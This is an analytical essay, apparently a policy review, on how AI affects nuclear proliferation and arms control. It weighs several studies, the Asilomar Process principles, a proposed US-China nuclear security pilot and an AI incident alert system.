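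Allison and Herzog reply that AI differs from hardware. Because ordinary businesses use general-purpose AI, most states will already have people who know how to work with it. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military's drone operations. Less experienced staff could also use a language model to work through problems, which would give them some of the know-how that Khan's buyers lacked.

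The drone comparison is only partly convincing. The racers already had the skill the army needed, whereas an engineer who is good at using a chatbot may know nothing about handling nuclear material. The two sides mainly disagree about whether AI can teach tacit knowledge, and neither has tested this in a nuclear setting. Montgomery writes about AI mostly as a tool for detection, where results have also been mixed. In one trial, machine learning applied to news articles failed to spot known proliferation risks.

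North Korea fits Montgomery's argument less well. It chose a better centrifuge design than Iran and Libya did and moved quickly to make the parts itself. Montgomery accepts that this has probably enlarged its stockpile, although North Korea's first test used plutonium. The ten or so advanced states on which Allison and Herzog base their attempt rate should be better at absorbing technology than Libya was. Montgomery's barriers would then be least effective against the states the model covers, though many of those states have never shown much interest in a bomb.

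### "An accelerator, not an equaliser"

Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, reach a conclusion closer to Montgomery's. Bajema is Herzog's colleague at the James Martin Center. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded the research, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation released the paper in January 2026, according to Bajema and Zarka's publication page. They interviewed and surveyed specialists, with 20 to 42 people answering each main nuclear question, and held a workshop on how things might change over the next five to ten years.

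The experts Bajema and Zarka consulted expected AI to speed up parts of weapons development but to help capable states more than beginners. Bajema and Zarka summarise the effect on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". AI can help with simulations, manufacturing and supply chains, but it can't produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, and most design data are classified. They also stress intent, because a state that could build a bomb more easily may still not want one. Allison and Herzog include all such motives in the rate at which states attempt to build a bomb.

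The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Bajema and Zarka mainly ask whether AI could help new actors get nuclear weapons, while Allison and Herzog ask whether it helps states stay hidden. But Bajema and Zarka also list ways in which AI, combined with 3D printing and robotics, could shorten timelines, shrink production sites and help a state avoid detection. If AI helps capable states most, those states include Allison and Herzog's ten. The survey still only records opinions, mostly from the United States and its allies, and opinions about AI quickly become outdated.

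The Limited scenario, in which AI plateaus at graduate-student level, is out of date as a description of AI. That plateau was still possible when Allison and Herzog published their paper online in September 2025, but AI has since passed that level. By late 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical results that had eluded specialists for decades.

It could still be roughly right as a description of secret weapons programmes. The hiding score measures how well a state can conceal a programme, which depends on factories, materials and people as well as software. If physical work remained the bottleneck, AI could double in ability every seven months while P grew at 0.23 a year. Bajema and Zarka list three developments that would change their verdict: robots that can do hands-on tasks, models that master the basic laws of physics and chemistry, and AI that advances science by itself. Progress in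 mathematics is a step towards the third, but it is weak evidence of whether a machine can teach someone to run an enrichment plant.

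## The restraint Herzog proposes and the objections to it

### Treaties that count weapons

New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, allowed each country to deploy up to 1,550 warheads and to inspect the other's bases to check the declared numbers. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Shaw and colleagues think even a working treaty of this kind would be a poor model for AI.

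If two rivals agreed to use at most ten AI models each in their warning systems, they would first have to settle what counts as one model, since an operator can copy software in minutes and retrain it later. An inspector who found ten would still not know what information the models received or whether officers felt free to ignore them. Shaw and colleagues hold that the threat depends much more on factors like these than on the model itself.

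The existing forums have made little progress on AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, has a review conference about every five years, and the 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without consensus. Williams (2026), in *Disarmament by Replacement*, says the dispute was ostensibly over language about Iran, but attributes the deeper trouble to a decades-old argument about when nuclear-armed states should disarm. Consensus would not have helped with AI, because negotiators had already cut every reference to it from the draft. The UN General Assembly did adopt a nonbinding resolution on AI in nuclear command and control in December 2025, which Herzog and colleagues take as a sign that governments have begun to acknowledge the danger.

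Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) gives a wider reason for pessimism about treaties. The Cold War model had two superpowers, but China's build-up has created a third nuclear peer. Governments are also spending on deterrence instead of cooperation. France plans a larger arsenal, and the United States plans much stronger missile defences.

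### Restraint before release

Anticipatory arms control seeks restraint before a technology becomes militarised or hard to restrict. Shaw and colleagues think there is less room for restraint on AI once a company releases a capability or nuclear planners adopt it. A company can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and planners who have built their procedures around a tool will be reluctant to give it up.

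On 7 April 2026, the day before the first Asilomar meeting, Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown security flaws in software. Anthropic made this decision itself. Herzog and colleagues observe that the industry has often stopped short of restricting commercially valuable models, and they use the case to argue for a standing forum in which AI developers and outside security experts jointly decide which emerging capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits.

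In a nuclear case, a laboratory might find during testing that its new model is much better than the last one at correcting simulations of explosives. The staff could measure the improvement, but they couldn't tell whether it would save a bomb designer a week or two years. A weapons scientist could tell, though secrecy laws might stop them from fully explaining their judgment. Together, the staff and the scientist could recommend an ordinary release, access for vetted customers only, or a delay.

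Neither Shaw and colleagues nor the Asilomar principles give the forum power to stop a release. It would have to rely on persuasion or on governments choosing to act on its advice. Review before release would also do nothing about a model a spy had already stolen.

### The Asilomar Process

The James Martin Center held the first meeting on 8 and 9 April 2026 in Pacific Grove, California. More than 100 experts attended from universities, think tanks, governments, US national laboratories and the AI industry. Shaw and colleagues wanted to bridge the gap between people who fear that AI will end humanity and people who fear a "bomb in a cave" that terrorists or a weak state might build with AI's help. They think most of the nuclear and biological risk may lie between these two scenarios. Herzog's work also falls there, since the proliferators in his model with Allison are technically advanced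 states.

The conference secretariat adopted the seven principles after further deliberation. No state has signed them, and they don't bind the people who attended. Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and multiple states have endorsed the need for a continuing process, which is a much weaker commitment than accepting the principles.

The name recalls a 1975 meeting at the same site, where biologists discussed recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had already paused some experiments, and at Asilomar they agreed that most could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. The meeting is a good precedent for experts agreeing on restraint before anyone knows how dangerous a technology is. It is a weaker precedent for enforcement because the US government funded much of the research and could make its grants conditional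 on safety rules, whereas frontier AI companies depend mostly on private investors and customers.

Shaw and colleagues also take inspiration from the Pugwash Conferences, founded in 1957, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and later won the Nobel Peace Prize. Pugwash had no authority over governments either. Its scientists advised the states that owned the weapons, whereas some Asilomar participants work for the companies that own the technology. Those employees could change a product without waiting for a treaty, but they have a financial interest in the outcome.

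Herzog's own essay for *The Nonproliferation Review* is subtitled *A Process-Based Approach to Artificial Intelligence and Weapons of Mass Destruction*. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Stephen Herzog Articles* page, the essay sets out the many ways AI is reshaping the politics of these weapons. "Process-based" would also suit the Asilomar texts, which rely on repeated meetings and principles open to revision rather than a fixed limit.

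The next meeting is due in April 2027, with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab as partners. Shaw and colleagues want it to reach beyond people who already agree with them, since many firms and investors don't yet see nuclear restraint as their responsibility. They also warn that a process run mainly by powerful Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy.

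### What the principles would require

The first principle says that AI must reinforce the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons and "never erode" them. Taken literally, this could stop a laboratory from releasing almost any model that is good at physics, because the model might slightly help a weapons designer. The principle makes more sense as a rule about priorities, under which a laboratory should drop any feature that would clearly make nuclear use easier, however well it would sell.

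The third principle, which is mostly for governments, calls for confidence-building measures, which lower mistrust without limiting weapons, and "behavioral arms control", which restricts what states do instead of what they own. In a 1972 agreement, for example, the US and Soviet navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, without giving up any ships. A modern equivalent might be a promise to keep AI-driven cyber tools out of each other's nuclear command networks. The principle also supports using AI to improve communication in a crisis.

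Berke and colleagues ask the most of AI companies in the fourth principle. Developers should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether these lower practical barriers to weapons or change anyone's incentives, and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. Considering incentives requires much more than testing whether a chatbot will explain how to build a bomb. For example, a company's software for finding farm vehicles in satellite images might also find missile trucks. That could make a nuclear-armed state fear for its forces, even though the software contains no weapons knowledge. The company would need someone who understands deterrence to notice this, and Shaw and colleagues say qualified people are scarce.

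The fifth principle would matter most to an inspectorate such as the IAEA. It allows AI in monitoring only if the results meet existing standards for explainability, validity and the origin of data, and humans remain accountable. If a program flagged a building as a possible enrichment plant, the agency would need to show which images and features led to that result, because a suspicion score alone would not be enough to accuse a government.

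Berke and colleagues also want inspectorates to protect these models, so that proliferators can't use them to escape detection. A state with a stolen copy could keep changing its camouflage until the program no longer detected the building. Protecting the models conflicts somewhat with explainability, because the more an inspectorate reveals about how it found one site, the easier it becomes to hide the next. The inspectorate could let a small group of cleared experts examine the model, but the accused government might not trust them.

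The sixth principle is that governments that restrict access to dangerous capabilities should also try to reduce the reasons for wanting them. This fits Allison and Herzog's advice to combine limits on model weights with security guarantees. It would also make AI controls more like the NPT, which offers help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons. A government that lost access to the best AI models and got nothing in return would have little reason to cooperate.

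### Civilian uses and early commitments

Shaw and colleagues themselves raise the problem of verification, citing Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's work on "dual-use deception". Vaynman and Volpe argue that restraint is harder when outsiders can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is deeply embedded in the armed forces and the economy. AI has both features. To find out whether a defence ministry's model schedules repairs or picks targets, inspectors might have to see its data and the systems connected to it, and few ministries would let a rival look that closely. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin reaches a similar conclusion about nuclear uses of AI.

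Herzog and his co-authors respond to this by shifting the restraint to laboratories, which can examine their own models before release without letting in a foreign inspector. This avoids part of the problem, but other countries still have to trust the laboratory's account of what it found, and it doesn't help with models that militaries build for themselves.

States may also refuse to commit themselves early. Perry World House says the obstacles to agreement include the wish to stay flexible while a technology is new, the pace of change, and the role of private companies. Williams's history of disarmament shows that states have often given up weapons they no longer needed, but almost never ones they still valued. Anticipatory arms control would require states to accept limits before they know how valuable a technology is.

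Such limits are possible, as the 1967 Outer Space Treaty showed by banning nuclear weapons in orbit before any state had stationed them there. Uncertainty about who would benefit from these weapons may have helped by giving governments less reason to oppose a ban. But orbiting bombs had no civilian market, and the superpowers already had missiles that could serve the same purpose. Governments already expect AI to be valuable, so the precedent is only modestly encouraging.

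Perry World House considers these obstacles real but often overstated. In its view, the pace that matters is how fast armed forces can absorb AI, which is slow enough that an agreement reached now would remain relevant for years. It also sees AI's commercial origins as an advantage, because negotiators can refer to companies' partly public standards and tests without exposing classified programmes. The slower timetable is somewhat at odds with the urgency in Shaw and colleagues' article, and it seems more plausible for command and control than for proliferators' use of commercial models.

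### Would AI arms control harm the United States?

A much more hostile argument comes from Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They don't mention Herzog, and they begin from a premise that Shaw and colleagues share, namely that states can't count and cap AI as if it were a class of weapons. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would see no change. (The AI model Claude 4.7 wrote most of this part of their article, as a footnote explains.)

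From there they reach the opposite conclusion. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts and institutions make the United States comply. They compare the expected cheating with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They also believe China is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, so a general slowdown would help it catch up. They want Washington to develop AI as quickly as possible and deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea access to chips, cloud computing, software and skilled people, instead of negotiating.

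Dodge and Hochberg partly admit that their alternative, export controls on chips, is also hard to enforce. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg reply that better enforcement could preserve the West's advantage for up to ten years. Chips are at least physical objects that customs officers can look for. But export controls wouldn't stop an American or Chinese leader from trusting a faulty warning system in the meantime.

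The argument about cheating is strongest against a treaty that limits AI development in general, which the Asilomar principles don't propose. It is weaker against human control of nuclear launch, because a government that secretly automated its arsenal would risk malfunctions, and the automation wouldn't help deter enemies who didn't know about it.

The argument does have force against the fourth principle, though. Suppose every American laboratory carefully tests whether its models would help someone conceal a nuclear programme, but one Chinese laboratory releases an untested model that anyone can download. A proliferator could then use the Chinese model. If that model is somewhat weaker than the American ones, American restraint may still delay the proliferator, but by less as the gap closes. Shaw and colleagues' article came out at about the same time as Dodge and Hochberg's and doesn't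 answer this point directly. Its call for wider participation would help only if Chinese developers took part and applied the same tests.

### A six-month pilot with China

Herzog's more specific proposal for bringing China in is a six-month US–China pilot, according to a summary by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The pilot would test whether AI can better protect civilian nuclear materials and facilities against theft, sabotage and terrorism.

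This looks like a sensible place to begin. Neither government wants terrorists to obtain nuclear material, and the United States loses nothing if China guards its reactors better. The pilot could also leave out nuclear forces, so a failure would be embarrassing but wouldn't affect either side's deterrent.

Thorpe describes a precedent, a nuclear security training centre that the United States and China built together 35 kilometres from Tiananmen Square. Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao agreed on it in 2011, and it opened in 2016. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, and two Chinese organisations held an unofficial dialogue there in July 2026. According to NTI (2026), competition between the two countries has derailed official engagement on nuclear security. The building and the personal contacts still exist, but a government pilot would have to revive official cooperation.

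Real thefts are too rare to show within six months whether the software works, so a pilot would probably need staged intrusions. If guards catch 80% of intruders now and would catch 90% with AI, the pilot would need about 200 drills with the software and 200 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference, or roughly 15 drills a week. Several sites could manage this, but one or two would struggle. The organisers would also have to count false alarms, because guards soon learn to ignore a system that keeps reporting animals.

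Sharing the results could be dangerous, since a list of successful intrusions would help a thief. The two countries could run the drills at a mock facility and exchange only overall figures. Each could also use its own software. This would partly answer an objection that Dodge and Hochberg might raise, since they warn that the Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s spread nuclear technology and training that sometimes ended up in weapons programmes.

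Even if a pilot succeeded, cooperation might not spread to harder subjects. Working together on guarding reactors might make it easier for officials to discuss warning systems, but the pilot might also have succeeded because it avoided the subjects the two militaries care about most.

### An alert system for AI incidents

The two governments have since discussed something closer to crisis management. On 20 September 2026, after talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Outside experts said these could include AI-enabled cyberattacks and major model failures, according to nuclear-news' *US proposes AI alert system with China* (2026). Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that AI was also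 on the agenda for Xi Jinping's White House visit that month.

A few days before Bessent's announcement, a group of US and Chinese security experts warned, in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The group's proposals, listed in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, include a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, human control over consequential cyberattacks, and red lines around nuclear systems.

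An alert system is a confidence-building measure of the kind the third Asilomar principle recommends. An alert would come after something had gone wrong, whereas under anticipatory arms control, Herzog and his co-authors want people to judge a capability before its release. An alert system would also be easier to accept because neither country would have to slow its AI industry. This matters because President Trump has promised not to "hinder or stifle" American companies.

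Its weakness is that a government could lie in a warning. If Chinese software entered a US command network, Beijing could say that the software had acted on its own, but it would have reason to say the same if the attack were deliberate, and Washington would have little time to check. The message would be more believable if it came before the Americans noticed the intrusion and included technical details that helped them stop it. Sending warnings regularly about minor incidents would also give each side a record by which to judge the other's honesty.

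Perry World House's project, launched in November 2026, looks for measures of this sort that could win support in the short and longer term. It starts from what Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept, while the Asilomar Process starts with laboratories and weapons experts. Perry World House is therefore better placed to find a deal between governments, and Asilomar is better placed to influence a model before its release. Neither can do much about a laboratory that does not take part unless that laboratory's government steps in.
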